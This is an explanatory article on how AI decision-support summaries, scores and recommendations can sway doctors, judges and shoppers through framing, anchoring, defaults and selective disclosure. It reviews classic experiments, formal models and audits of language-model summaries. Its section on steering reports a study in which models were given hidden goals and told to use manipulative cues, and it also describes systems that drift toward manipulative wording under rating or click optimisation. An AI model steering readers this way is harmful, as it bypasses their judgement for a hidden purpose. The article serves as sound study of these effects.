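# How AI Decision-Support Outputs Can Exploit Cognitive Biases Through Framing, Anchoring and Presentation

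## Decision-support outputs and the biases that presentation can trigger

A decision-support output is a summary, score, flag, ranking or recommendation that an AI system gives to a person who makes the decision. A doctor may read a generated summary of a patient's record before choosing a treatment, a judge may see a risk score before a bail hearing, and a search engine user may read an AI-generated paragraph above the links. An output can influence the decision even when every statement in it is true, because people respond to how information is presented as well as to its content. Psychologists have studied such responses since the 1970s, mostly with questionnaires and classroom experiments, and much of the current concern about AI outputs rests on that older work.

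Designers of decision-support outputs cannot avoid some choices about presentation. A patient's record may run to hundreds of pages, so a summary has to leave most of it out and put the rest in some order. If several numbers bear on the case, one of them has to come first. The same result can be worded in equally correct ways, such as "90 of 100 patients survive" and "10 of 100 die". A set of options usually has a default, such as the treatment already under way or a box that the software has ticked. Designers can make these choices well or badly, but no version of the output is wholly neutral.

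### The classic experiments

A framing effect is a change in choice that comes from describing the same facts differently. The best-known demonstration is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), which asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72 percent chose the certain programme. Another group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this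 group chose the certain programme.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal through the reference point, the state from which a person counts gains and losses. Describing outcomes as lives saved makes survivors count as gains, while describing them as deaths makes victims count as losses. People tend to play safe with gains and gamble to avoid losses, a pattern the two psychologists had already described mathematically in prospect theory. They also noted that the frame people adopt depends partly on their own norms and habits, so the same wording may affect readers differently.

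They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Of 100 patients who had surgery, 90 survived the operation and 34 were alive after five years. Of 100 who had radiation, all survived the treatment and 22 were alive after five years. Some respondents saw these figures as numbers of survivors and others as numbers of deaths. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18 percent preferred radiation in the survival version and 44 percent in the mortality version, and that the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for clinic patients. Surgery was also more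 popular when the researchers named the two treatments instead of leaving them unidentified, and when they gave life expectancy instead of cumulative probabilities. The physicians were answering as imaginary patients, so the study bears more directly on their own preferences than on how they treat other people.

Part of that shift may come from a misreading. The mortality version gave running totals of 10 deaths during or just after surgery, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of five years, so the 32 already included the 10. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found an even larger effect than the original, with 81.3 percent choosing surgery in the survival version and 20.0 percent in the mortality version. But many of the students who read the mortality version thought the arithmetic was wrong, because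 10, 32 and 66 add up to 108 deaths among 100 patients. In a further experiment, Macchi and Zulato rewrote the later figures as "22 more" and "34 more", and the framing effect disappeared. They argue that people in ordinary conversation expect each number to add something new, so these readers had been comparing the wrong totals. If they are right, designers can remove much of this effect by writing frequencies clearly. Their explanation does not apply to the disease problem, which contains no running totals.

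Anchoring occurs when a number or judgement seen earlier pulls a later estimate towards it more than its information value justifies. Tversky and Kahneman describe the standard demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. The participants then estimated the percentage themselves. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who had seen 10 and 45 percent among those who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

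An anchor can also come from a person's own half-finished reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 through 8. The median estimate was 2,250 when the numbers were listed in descending order and 512 when they were listed in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from there, so their estimates depended on the order of the numbers.

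Because the wheel's number carried no information, any movement towards it was anchoring. A risk score usually carries some information, so a sensible reader ought to move towards it. Only the excess movement counts as anchoring, and measuring it requires some idea of how far the reader should have moved. A shifted estimate also doesn't always lead to a different decision. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients* (2007), Brewer, Chapman and colleagues sent Iowa physicians the case of a woman with a possible blood clot in the lung. They asked some whether the chance of a clot was above or below 1 percent, and others whether it was above or below 90 percent. The physicians' own estimates then averaged 23 percent after the low number and 53 percent after the high one, but their treatment choices did not differ.

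The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more because one already has it. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers received a coffee mug and named the price at which they would part with it, buyers named the price they would pay for one, and choosers said at each price whether they would rather have a mug or the money. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $2.87 for buyers and $3.12 for choosers. The gap between sellers and choosers is the most informative because both groups would end up with either a mug or cash, but only the sellers thought of the mug as theirs. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler also describe an exchange experiment by Knetsch in which 89 percent of students first given a mug kept it when offered a chocolate bar instead, while only 10 percent of those first given chocolate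 swapped it for a mug. Of students given a free choice between the two, 56 percent took the mug.

Extending the mug results to a course of treatment requires some caution. In informal pilot experiments, the same researchers had the impression that the effect was most consistent when people physically possessed the item and weaker when they had only a right to receive it later. Still, a summary that describes a change of treatment as giving up the present one puts the reader in something like the seller's position, with the present treatment as the reference point.

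Presentation can also act on other biases. Order effects are changes in judgement caused by the sequence of information, favouring either what comes first (primacy) or what comes last (recency). A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing, and people tend to stay with it, either to save effort or because they read it as advice. Automation bias means following an automated output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. It depends more on the source of the output than on its wording, so it can compound the other effects. For example, a reader who would have questioned a colleague's opening number may accept one chosen by software.

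The framing and anchoring results have held up well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a 2014 project by Klein and colleagues, repeated 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, including the 1981 framing problem and a later version of the anchoring task. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found an average difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which stays large after correction for publication bias. However, results vary widely between studies, and numbers that people merely happen to see have little or no effect. The endowment effect is more contested. According to the Wikipedia article *Endowment effect*, many studies have found a gap between buying and selling prices, but Plott and Zeiler blame it on faulty experimental designs, and Shogren and colleagues found little of it for goods with close substitutes.

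### One record, two summaries

The following case is invented. A 68-year-old man has a heart condition for which he takes tablets, and his doctor is considering an operation. On admission an automated score put his chance of dying from the operation at 12 percent; a heart scan later brought the estimate down to 5 percent. A hospital system could summarise the record like this:

> The risk score on admission was a 12 percent chance of death from the operation. The heart scan lowered this estimate to 5 percent. The patient has taken tablets for three years and tolerates them well. Surgery would mean giving them up. Of 100 similar patients who have the operation, 5 die within a month and 30 within five years. Of 100 who take tablets, none die within a month and 40 die within five years.

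It could also summarise the record like this:

> The options are an operation or tablets, which the patient has taken for three years and tolerates well. Of 100 similar patients who have the operation, 95 are alive after a month and 70 after five years. Of 100 who take tablets, all are alive after a month and 60 after five years. His estimated chance of surviving the operation is 95 percent based on the heart scan and 88 percent based on the score on admission.

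Both summaries are true and contain the same figures, so checking either against the record would reveal no errors. If the classic findings carry over, each difference in the first version works against surgery. The outdated 12 percent comes before the better estimate and may bias the doctor's own estimate upward. The death figures make the immediate danger of the operation stand out, as they did in the lung cancer study, and a hurried reader might even add the 5 to the 30. The first version also presents the tablets as something to lose.

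A real doctor might not decide differently, since an experienced one may already know the figures or convert deaths into survivors out of habit. An experiment with these two summaries also could not show which difference between them was responsible for any effect. To show that, a researcher needs a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs or outputs that differ in only one respect. It is also unclear which summary is distorted, because leaving out the admission score would remove both the anchor and a fact that some doctors would want to know.

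### How an output comes to be skewed

The first summary may have made the operation look worse by accident. Perhaps the template lists entries by date, so the oldest score comes first, or the language model picked up the gloomy tone of one nurse's note. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) looks for this kind of skew by checking whether a summary differs in sentiment from its source and whether it draws more on the opening of the source than on the middle. The paper assumes that such shifts influence readers, based on the older psychology research.

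Optimising a system for clicks or approval can also skew its outputs. Suppose developers adjust a system using doctors' ratings of its summaries, and doctors rate cautious-sounding summaries a little higher. Over many rounds, the system will drift towards emphasising deaths and placing warnings early, although no one asked for either. A news or shopping service that optimises for clicks can similarly drift towards whatever wording gets people to click. Because the skew comes from the measure the developers chose, it will tend to return after a correction unless they change the measure.

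A summary can also be skewed by design. An insurer that would prefer not to pay for operations might instruct the system to discourage them. This is steering, which means directing a system to move people towards a chosen option by any means. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two forms. In explicit steering, the model is given a hidden goal and told to use particular manipulative cues to pursue it, while in non-explicit steering it is given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. The second, milder form matters a good deal for decision support, because a model barred from making false statements can still choose the order, the wording and the default.

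An investigator cannot tell from a summary's text alone which of these histories produced it, and would need the instructions, the training objective or a large sample of outputs. The remedies also differ, since a better template will not stop an insurer from deliberately slanting summaries.

### Persuasion, nudging and manipulation

A decision-support output has to influence some decisions to be useful, so philosophers and the people who evaluate AI models try to separate acceptable from unacceptable kinds of influence. Akbulut and colleagues, who draw on philosophers such as Robert Noggle, describe rational persuasion as a process with open goals that offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to reflect on them. It succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's scrutiny. In their account, manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability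 to reason, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Nudging changes how options are arranged, for example by setting a default, and coercion forcibly restricts which options people have.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Suppose a hospital wants frightened patients to consent to a beneficial operation, so it has its system describe the operation only in terms of survival. The patients may well end up better off, in which case the outcome isn't harmful. On this account, the process is still harmful if the hospital chose the wording to bypass their deliberation. People who judge influence by its results will find this too strict, which is an old disagreement in medicine.

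Defaults are hard to classify because the same default can be an ordinary nudge or exploitation, depending on whose purpose it serves. If a system ticks the box for the treatment that a clinical guideline recommends, includes a note explaining this, and makes the box easy to untick, the default is an ordinary nudge. If the system ticks the same box because a manufacturer has paid for it, the psychological mechanism is the same, but the default serves the manufacturer's purpose, and the doctor would not accept the reason for it on learning of it. Exploitation, as a term for the objectionable cases, means influence that works through a known bias rather than through reasons and serves a purpose other than the decision-maker's. An accidental skew is not exploitation, even where it does as much damage, because it serves no one's purpose.

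The phrase "not through reasons" is problematic because framing can itself convey a reason. When a surgeon tells a patient that 90 of 100 people survive, the patient may infer that the surgeon favours operating, and a surgeon's opinion is a kind of reason. Macchi and Zulato stress that people take in what a speaker implies as well as what the speaker literally says. Some apparent framing effects may therefore be fair inferences about the speaker. Such inferences are less reliable with generated text, because the wording may come from a template or a quirk of training rather than a considered view of the case.

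The definition of exploitation used here covers influence that a system has learned through optimisation as well as influence that someone designed. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, but nobody deliberately chose the wording in the example of the doctors' ratings. One could argue that the developers become responsible once they know about the drift and leave it in place. The definition used here instead follows the view that intent matters less than whether the system reliably gains by getting around people's judgement.

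## Formal models: why wording and reference points can change a choice

An experiment can show that presentation changes choices without showing why. Formal models help explain the effect by making assumptions about the reader precise enough to calculate what that reader would do. Changing one assumption at a time then shows which of them produces the effect. The explanation is only as reliable as the assumptions. Quite different models also sometimes predict the same behaviour, so it can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a reader is biased.

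### Framing and the value function

In prospect theory, people value each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, based on choices between money gambles, give a gain of x the value x^0.88 and a loss of x the value −2.25 × x^0.88. Because the exponent is below 1, each further unit counts a little less than the one before, so the step from 0 to 100 deaths feels larger than the step from 500 to 600. The loss weight, 2.25, makes a loss count a bit more than twice as much as an equal gain.

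In the survival version of the disease problem, saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. The gamble offers a one-in-three chance of saving 600, which is worth a third of 600^0.88, or about 93, so the reader takes the sure option. In the death version, 400 certain deaths come to about 195 before the loss weight is applied, and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths comes to about 186. Multiplying by the loss weight gives −439 and −418, so the gamble is now the less bad option.

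The curvature of the value function produces this reversal. If the exponent were 1, the sure option and the gamble would tie in both versions, at 200 lives saved or 400 lost. People often attribute the reversal to loss aversion, but the loss weight multiplies both options in the death version, so it cannot change which one ranks higher.

The calculation also omits the theory's claim that people distort probabilities as well as outcomes. With the 1992 estimates, a one-in-three chance of a gain counts as about 0.34, which barely affects the first comparison. A two-in-three chance of a loss counts as only about 0.56, which makes the gamble in the death version look even better. The model predicts which way choices will shift but not how many people will switch. An exponent fitted to money may not suit human lives, and the calculation assumes that readers adopt the reference point the wording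 suggests.

### How far should a reader move towards a number?

There are two common measures of anchoring. The anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995, compares two groups who saw different anchors:

> anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchors did. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. The index for the Iowa physicians who judged the chance of a blood clot is similar, about 0.34, using their average estimates in place of medians.

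Weight of advice follows one person instead of comparing groups:

> weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk at 4 percent, sees a score of 12 percent and settles on 8 percent. The doctor has moved half the distance to the score, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Calculating it requires a first estimate, which doctors in practice often don't make before they see the score. Having to make one may also change how they use the advice.

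Neither number shows whether the movement was a mistake. If the doctor's estimates and the score are both right on average, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate mixture gives the score a weight of

> doctor's error variance ÷ (doctor's error variance + score's error variance)

The right weight for a score exactly as accurate as the doctor is 0.5. If the score's typical error is half the doctor's, its variance is a quarter as large and the right weight is 0.8. If the score adds nothing to what the doctor already knows, the right weight is 0. The doctor who moved halfway toward the score could therefore have moved too little, too far or the right distance, so the right weight is the benchmark for anchoring.

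In the invented heart case, that benchmark is unusually clear because the estimate of 5 percent already accounts for the admission score of 12 percent. Any further shift towards 12 is therefore bias. The benchmark is less clear in most real cases, so researchers use either anchors that carry no information, like the wheel, or tasks in which they know how accurate the advice is.

### Do people anchor on AI predictions?

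*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) takes the second approach. It begins with a model of a person who chooses between two answers after seeing the facts of a case and an AI prediction. An ideal reasoner would multiply the odds from prior belief, the odds from the facts and the odds from the prediction. To represent bias, the model raises each of these to a power, where a power of 1 gives the item its proper weight. Anchoring on the AI is a power above 1 on the prediction (the paper calls this power beta), and confirmation bias is a power above 1 on the prior belief.

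For example, a student's record makes a pass three times as likely as a fail, but an AI system that is right 70 percent of the time predicts a fail. Alone, the prediction gives odds of 7 to 3 for a fail, so an unbiased reader with no prior leaning reaches odds of 9 to 7 for a pass and overrules the system. A reader with a beta of 2 squares the prediction's odds to 49 to 9 and reaches odds of 49 to 27 for a fail.

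The model treats the facts and the prediction as separate pieces of evidence. This is doubtful when the prediction is based on the same record the person has read, because giving both full weight counts some of the facts twice. In such cases, even a beta of 1 may be too high.

In their first experiment, 47 people recruited online predicted whether students would pass a class. They practised on 15 students and learned that the AI system was 85 percent accurate, which matched its accuracy on those 15. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction in view. For eight of these, the researchers had flipped a correct prediction to see whether people would catch the error. Each person had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in randomly ordered blocks. Disagreement with the flipped predictions rose from 48 percent at 10 seconds to 67 percent at 25 seconds. The 95 percent interval for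 the trend only just excluded zero, at 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second. Rastogi and colleagues took the result as support for the idea that people adjust too little from an anchor because adjusting takes effort, and so adjust further when they have more time.

The second experiment had 479 participants in five groups. This time the system lacked three useful facts that the participants could see, such as hours of study, so each had information the other didn't. One group worked without AI and had 25 seconds per student. The other four saw the system's predictions. One of these had a constant 17.5 seconds per student, one had a random mix of 10 and 25 seconds, and two had 25 seconds when the system's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. One of the last two groups also saw whether the confidence was low or high.

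| Group | Correct, all students | Correct when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Constant time | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time based on confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time based on confidence, confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The system alone was right about 60 percent of the time, so overall accuracy was nearly the same whoever decided. But when the system was wrong and unsure, seeing its prediction lowered people's accuracy by about 20 percentage points or more. Showing the confidence label and giving people the extra time reversed some of that loss. The study can't separate the effect of the label from that of the time, because no group saw the label without the matching time limits.

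Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to calling this behavior anchoring bias. The participants had been told that the system was 85 percent accurate and had watched it perform at that level, so they had good reason to follow it. Its real accuracy was 66.5 percent on the pool of test students and, after the flips, 58.3 percent on the predictions people saw in the first experiment. Collins argues that acting on information isn't a bias just because the information was false and led to a bad result. He also points out that the groups with AI did much better than the unaided group when the system was right. Measures that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions tended to make them less likely to follow correct ones too.

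The model's arithmetic supports his point. An unbiased reader who believes the 85 percent figure treats a prediction of "fail" as odds of 17 to 3. In the example above, that reader ends up at 17 to 9 for a fail. A reader with a beta of 2 who knows that the true accuracy is 70 percent ends up at almost the same odds. We can't tell these two readers apart by their agreement with the system. The effect of time doesn't settle the matter either, because a reader with more time also gets more evidence from the record and has better grounds to disagree.

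So the experiments show that a wrong prediction can keep people from using knowledge they would otherwise have used, but not that people gave the prediction more weight than they had reason to. A cleaner test would tell people the true accuracy, or hold it fixed and vary something irrelevant, such as whether the prediction appears before or after they read the record.

Collins goes further and suggests the usual problem is too little anchoring. He reanalysed data from an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people could alter a statistical model's forecasts. On average, the alterations made no difference to the error in one group and increased it in another. He also cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. That finding is weaker support than it seems, because a team can fall short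 by following bad advice as well as by ignoring good advice. Even if people underuse accurate advice on average, anchoring on the displayed number still matters when the number is out of date or somebody chose it to influence the decision.

### When a recommendation becomes the reference point

The loss weight made no difference in the disease problem, but it matters when a single option brings both gains and losses. In the invented heart case, surgery means 5 fewer survivors per 100 than tablets after a month and 10 more after five years. Suppose, for simplicity, that the doctor values the two dates separately. If tablets are the starting point, the early loss from switching to surgery weighs 2.25 × 5^0.88, or about 9.3, and the later gain is worth 10^0.88, or about 7.6, so the doctor stays with tablets. If surgery is the starting point, switching to tablets gains about 4.1 early and loses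 about 17.1 later, so the doctor stays with surgery. The doctor therefore keeps whichever treatment the summary presents as the current one, just as students who already had a mug tended to keep it.

A recommendation could serve as a starting point in the same way. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024) builds on a model that McLaughlin and Spiess first published in 2022, in which people treat a recommendation partly as information and partly as a default that carries a penalty for departing from it. The penalty can come from loss aversion, because a person who departs from the advice and turns out wrong compares the result with what following it would have brought. It can also come from institutions, since a doctor who overrules a warning and harms a patient may face more scrutiny than one who followed it, and a manager can more easily defend a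 bad hire that the software endorsed.

Suppose a judge thinks that releasing someone who then reoffends is three times as bad as detaining someone who would not have. Giving these errors weights of 3 and 1, the judge should detain whenever the chance of reoffending is above 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25 percent. If an algorithm recommends detention, and an error made against its advice feels 2.25 times as bad, the weight on a mistaken release rises from 3 to 6.75 and the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 7.75, or about 13 percent. If the algorithm recommends release instead, the weight on a mistaken detention rises from 1 to 2.25 and the threshold rises to 2.25 ÷ 5.25, or about 43 percent. These thresholds apply to the judge's estimate of the risk after taking the recommendation into account as evidence, so the shift is in addition to any change in the estimate itself. Field evidence suggests that bail recommendations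 change how much risk judges accept.

The shift makes decisions worse by the judge's own standards. A judge who has spoken to the defendant and believes the risk is 20 percent will detain anyway, so what the judge learned from the conversation doesn't affect the decision. The loss grows as the recommendation's pull gets stronger. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings, giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions on average than giving none.

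Their remedy is an algorithm that recommends an action only when following the advice is very likely to improve on what the person would have done unaided. If withholding a recommendation doesn't make the person more afraid of error, there is always a policy of this kind that does at least as well, on average, as either the person or the algorithm alone. Similarly, withholding a risk score can help a reader who feels bound by it, especially near the threshold, where the score gives little guidance about what to do. It can only hurt a reader who uses information perfectly. When the reader already has the full score, an explicit "detain" or "release" adds no information and only increases the pressure to follow the algorithm.

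These results assume that the designer and the reader want the same thing and that the reader understands how the software produces its recommendations. If their aims differ, the recommendations' influence on the reader works in the designer's favour. For example, an insurer that wanted fewer operations would have no reason to make its software withhold recommendations.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested withholding some recommendations in a hiring game with 1,083 online participants. Each participant made hiring decisions on 25 fictional applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant had applied for, but only the algorithm had data on personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, while those for sales and communications were mixed. Without recommendations, participants made the right decision 69.5 percent of the time. Recommendations based on the algorithm's best prediction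 raised this to 76.2 percent, about as accurate as the algorithm would have been alone. When the algorithm gave no recommendation for some personality types, accuracy was 78.8 percent.

The best result, 81.6 percent, came from an algorithm that always gave a recommendation. Its designers had ignored the engineers, whom people could judge unaided, and tuned the advice to the other two roles. When the same algorithm withheld some recommendations, the result was 80.1 percent. The difference is well within the margin of error, but a perfectly rational player would have done best with the version that withheld some. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that people do worse when the rules are complicated. About two in five of those who received recommendations got at least one question about their algorithm wrong.

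The game's results therefore support designing advice around what people already know, and they lend some support to withholding advice as one way to do that. The game didn't test whether people felt departures from the advice as losses. Participants mostly gained by overruling the algorithm, and they faced no audit.

### How close is this to the endowment effect?

As in the standard explanation of the endowment effect, the model's central mechanism is a reference point and losses that weigh more than gains. But the students who sold their mugs were certain to lose something they owned. A judge never owns a recommendation and, in the main version of the model, suffers the extra loss only if overruling it turns out to be a mistake. Part of that loss may be a realistic fear of blame, which has no counterpart in the mug experiment. A recommendation also usually provides information, whereas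 people learn little about what mugs are worth from being given one. People who stick with an algorithm's advice may therefore be showing an endowment effect, protecting themselves from blame or simply trusting a good source.

Very few studies, if any, directly test the endowment effect in AI-assisted decisions. Most work on the endowment effect and AI tests the models themselves. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) compares the lowest price at which a language model would give up an asset with the highest price it would pay for the same asset. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) gave ChatGPT and human participants a story about a collector who owns one of two extremely rare coins and then finds the other. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which used a ceramic mug, all the tested models reversed the usual gap when the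 wording was emotionally neutral, naming lower prices for selling than for buying. These were small open models such as Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1. None of these studies shows how a doctor responds to a summary that describes one treatment as the current one.

In a related experiment, *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023) tested framing and anchoring on 400 online participants. The participants searched for the best setting of two dials, first alone and then with an AI helper that controlled one of them. Some were collecting points and others were limiting their losses, and half knew the best possible score from the start. Both manipulations affected how people worked with the helper. Some participants, particularly those limiting losses, relied on it too much and got worse results. The experiment did not involve participants giving up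 anything they owned.

To test for an endowment effect, researchers could give doctors identical evidence on two treatments and randomly vary which one the summary describes as already under way. A third group would see both as new options, like the choosers in the mug experiment. Repeating the experiment with and without an AI label on the summary would show whether the source matters. The main difficulty is that doctors could reasonably infer that the patient has tolerated a treatment already under way, so all three groups would need the same information about tolerance.

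### Steering a reader who has no biases

All the effects so far depend on the reader being less than fully rational. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that someone who controls what information is produced can steer even a perfectly rational reader. In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, considers both errors equally bad, and knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and must then report the full result honestly.

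In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is more likely innocent than guilty. A perfectly accurate investigation leads to 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from a less accurate investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50 percent chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely, but a slightly more accurate investigation would remove the tie. The judge convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 of them are guilty and why the prosecutor chose this investigation.

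The prosecutor's strategy works because the judge's beliefs have to be right only on average. The judge thinks guilt is 50 percent likely in 60 cases and impossible in the other 40, which averages out to the original 30 percent. Lowering the judge's suspicion from 30 percent to zero in those 40 cases doesn't lose the prosecutor any convictions, since the judge would have acquitted those people anyway.

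The prosecutor's evidence does not make the judge more accurate. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the evidence, the judge is still right in 70, convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. A perfect investigation would have made all 100 decisions correct.

The prosecutor still benefits if the judge is loss-averse, although the numbers change. If the judge regards a wrongful conviction as 2.25 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the judge will convict only when an incriminating result implies at least a 69 percent chance of guilt. The prosecutor can still obtain about 43 convictions per 100 with a more accurate investigation. Robertson finds that the prosecutor benefits in this setting even when the judge is extremely loss-averse, as long as the prosecutor does not underestimate the judge's loss aversion. That condition matters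 because evidence aimed at a 50 percent threshold would never convince this judge, so nobody would be convicted.

A company that sells a treatment can be in the prosecutor's position if it also supplies the tool that flags patients for it. The company could set the tool's threshold to flag every patient who needs treatment and as many others as doctors will tolerate. Each flag would accurately reflect what the tool measured. The company would be steering doctors but not exploiting them, because it would rely on their reasoning rather than bypass it. Training doctors to resist framing and anchoring would not help, and neither would checking each flag against the patient's record. The doctors would need a more accurate test or a different threshold.

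The assumption of honest, complete reporting fits an alarm better than a generated summary. An alarm applies one fixed rule to every patient, and doctors can learn the rule. A system that writes summaries can choose which facts to include after seeing them, which Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor is not allowed to do. Readers could allow for the omissions if they knew how the system chose, but few know what it left out.

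## Audits of generated text: how summaries change tone and emphasis

Readers rarely know what a summary left out, but a researcher can check by comparing it with its source. An audit does this for hundreds or thousands of texts and counts how often the system changed the tone, favoured one part of the source or described similar people differently. Audits do not measure what readers do with the summaries.

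### How often summaries change tone

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) examined six language models' summaries of 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. The paper is the published version of the preprint on sentiment changes described earlier, and adds two models and an experiment on readers. The team chose reviews because a summary should keep the reviewer's opinion, and interviews because the team thought every part of an interview may matter.

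Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The framing-change fraction is the share of summaries whose label differs from that of their source:

> framing-change fraction = number of summaries with a different label from their source ÷ number of summaries

To measure emphasis, the researchers cut each source into three equal parts and calculated how closely the summary resembled each part. They used an embedding model, which turns a passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The primacy score is the share of summaries that are closer to the opening than to the middle by more than a fixed margin:

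> primacy score = number of summaries for which (similarity to first third − similarity to middle third) is above 0.05 ÷ number of summaries

A summary counts towards the score if its similarity is 0.90 to the opening and 0.84 to the middle, but not if the figures are 0.90 and 0.86. Similarity to the final third does not affect the score.

| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Primacy score, reviews | Primacy score, interviews |
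|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

On average, the label changed in 26.42 percent of cases and the primacy score was 10.12 percent. In the first version of the preprint, which covered only four models, the averages were 21.86 and 5.94 percent. Both rose when the team added Qwen and Gemma after a conference reviewer asked about them.

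All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the averages are a poor guide to what a current hospital system or search engine does. But the two newest models had the highest primacy scores and the highest rates of tone change in interviews, so the results don't suggest that the problem goes away as models improve.

The preprint reports the direction of the changes for the first four models. In reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6 to 7 percent of summaries from three models and 21 percent of those from Phi-3. In interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions. Reversals between positive and negative occurred in 4 percent of Phi-3's review summaries and less than 3 percent of summaries in every other case. These models therefore toned down praise more often than they added it, although ScienceBlog's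 *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes the models as amplifying it.

### What the two scores miss

A sentiment label is only a rough proxy for framing. The two invented summaries of the heart patient's record are both dry lists of facts, so a classifier could easily label both neutral. The framing-change fraction would then not capture the difference in framing between them.

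A summary can also change the label without misleading anyone. One of the paper's examples is a long review of a Samsung tablet that begins with praise and ends with the disappointed buyer returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentions the customisation and the apps, lists the faults and ends with the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. This counts as a framing change, but the summary arguably gives the buyer's verdict correctly.

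Some of the measured change in tone is likely to be noise, because the classifier makes mistakes too. Alessa and colleagues tested it on 500 Amazon reviews, with star ratings grouped into negative, neutral and positive, and it chose the right group 92 percent of the time. If it also mislabels 8 percent of texts in the audit, and its errors on a review and its summary are unrelated, it would give different labels to about 15 percent of pairs even if no summary had changed the tone. That is close to what three of the models scored on reviews. The real share of pairs affected by classifier error is probably lower, because a review that confuses the classifier will often have a summary that confuses it in the same way. Some of the 8 percent may also be reviews whose stars don't match their words.

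In the conference's public review discussion, an anonymous reviewer also objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison, so nobody could tell whether the models changed the tone more than a person would. Alessa and colleagues replied that human summarisers aren't a realistic alternative at the scale on which companies use these models, and that the useful question is whether the models' biases are acceptable. That is a fair answer for a company deciding whether to publish summaries at all, but it doesn't help separate bias from the ordinary effects of shortening a text.

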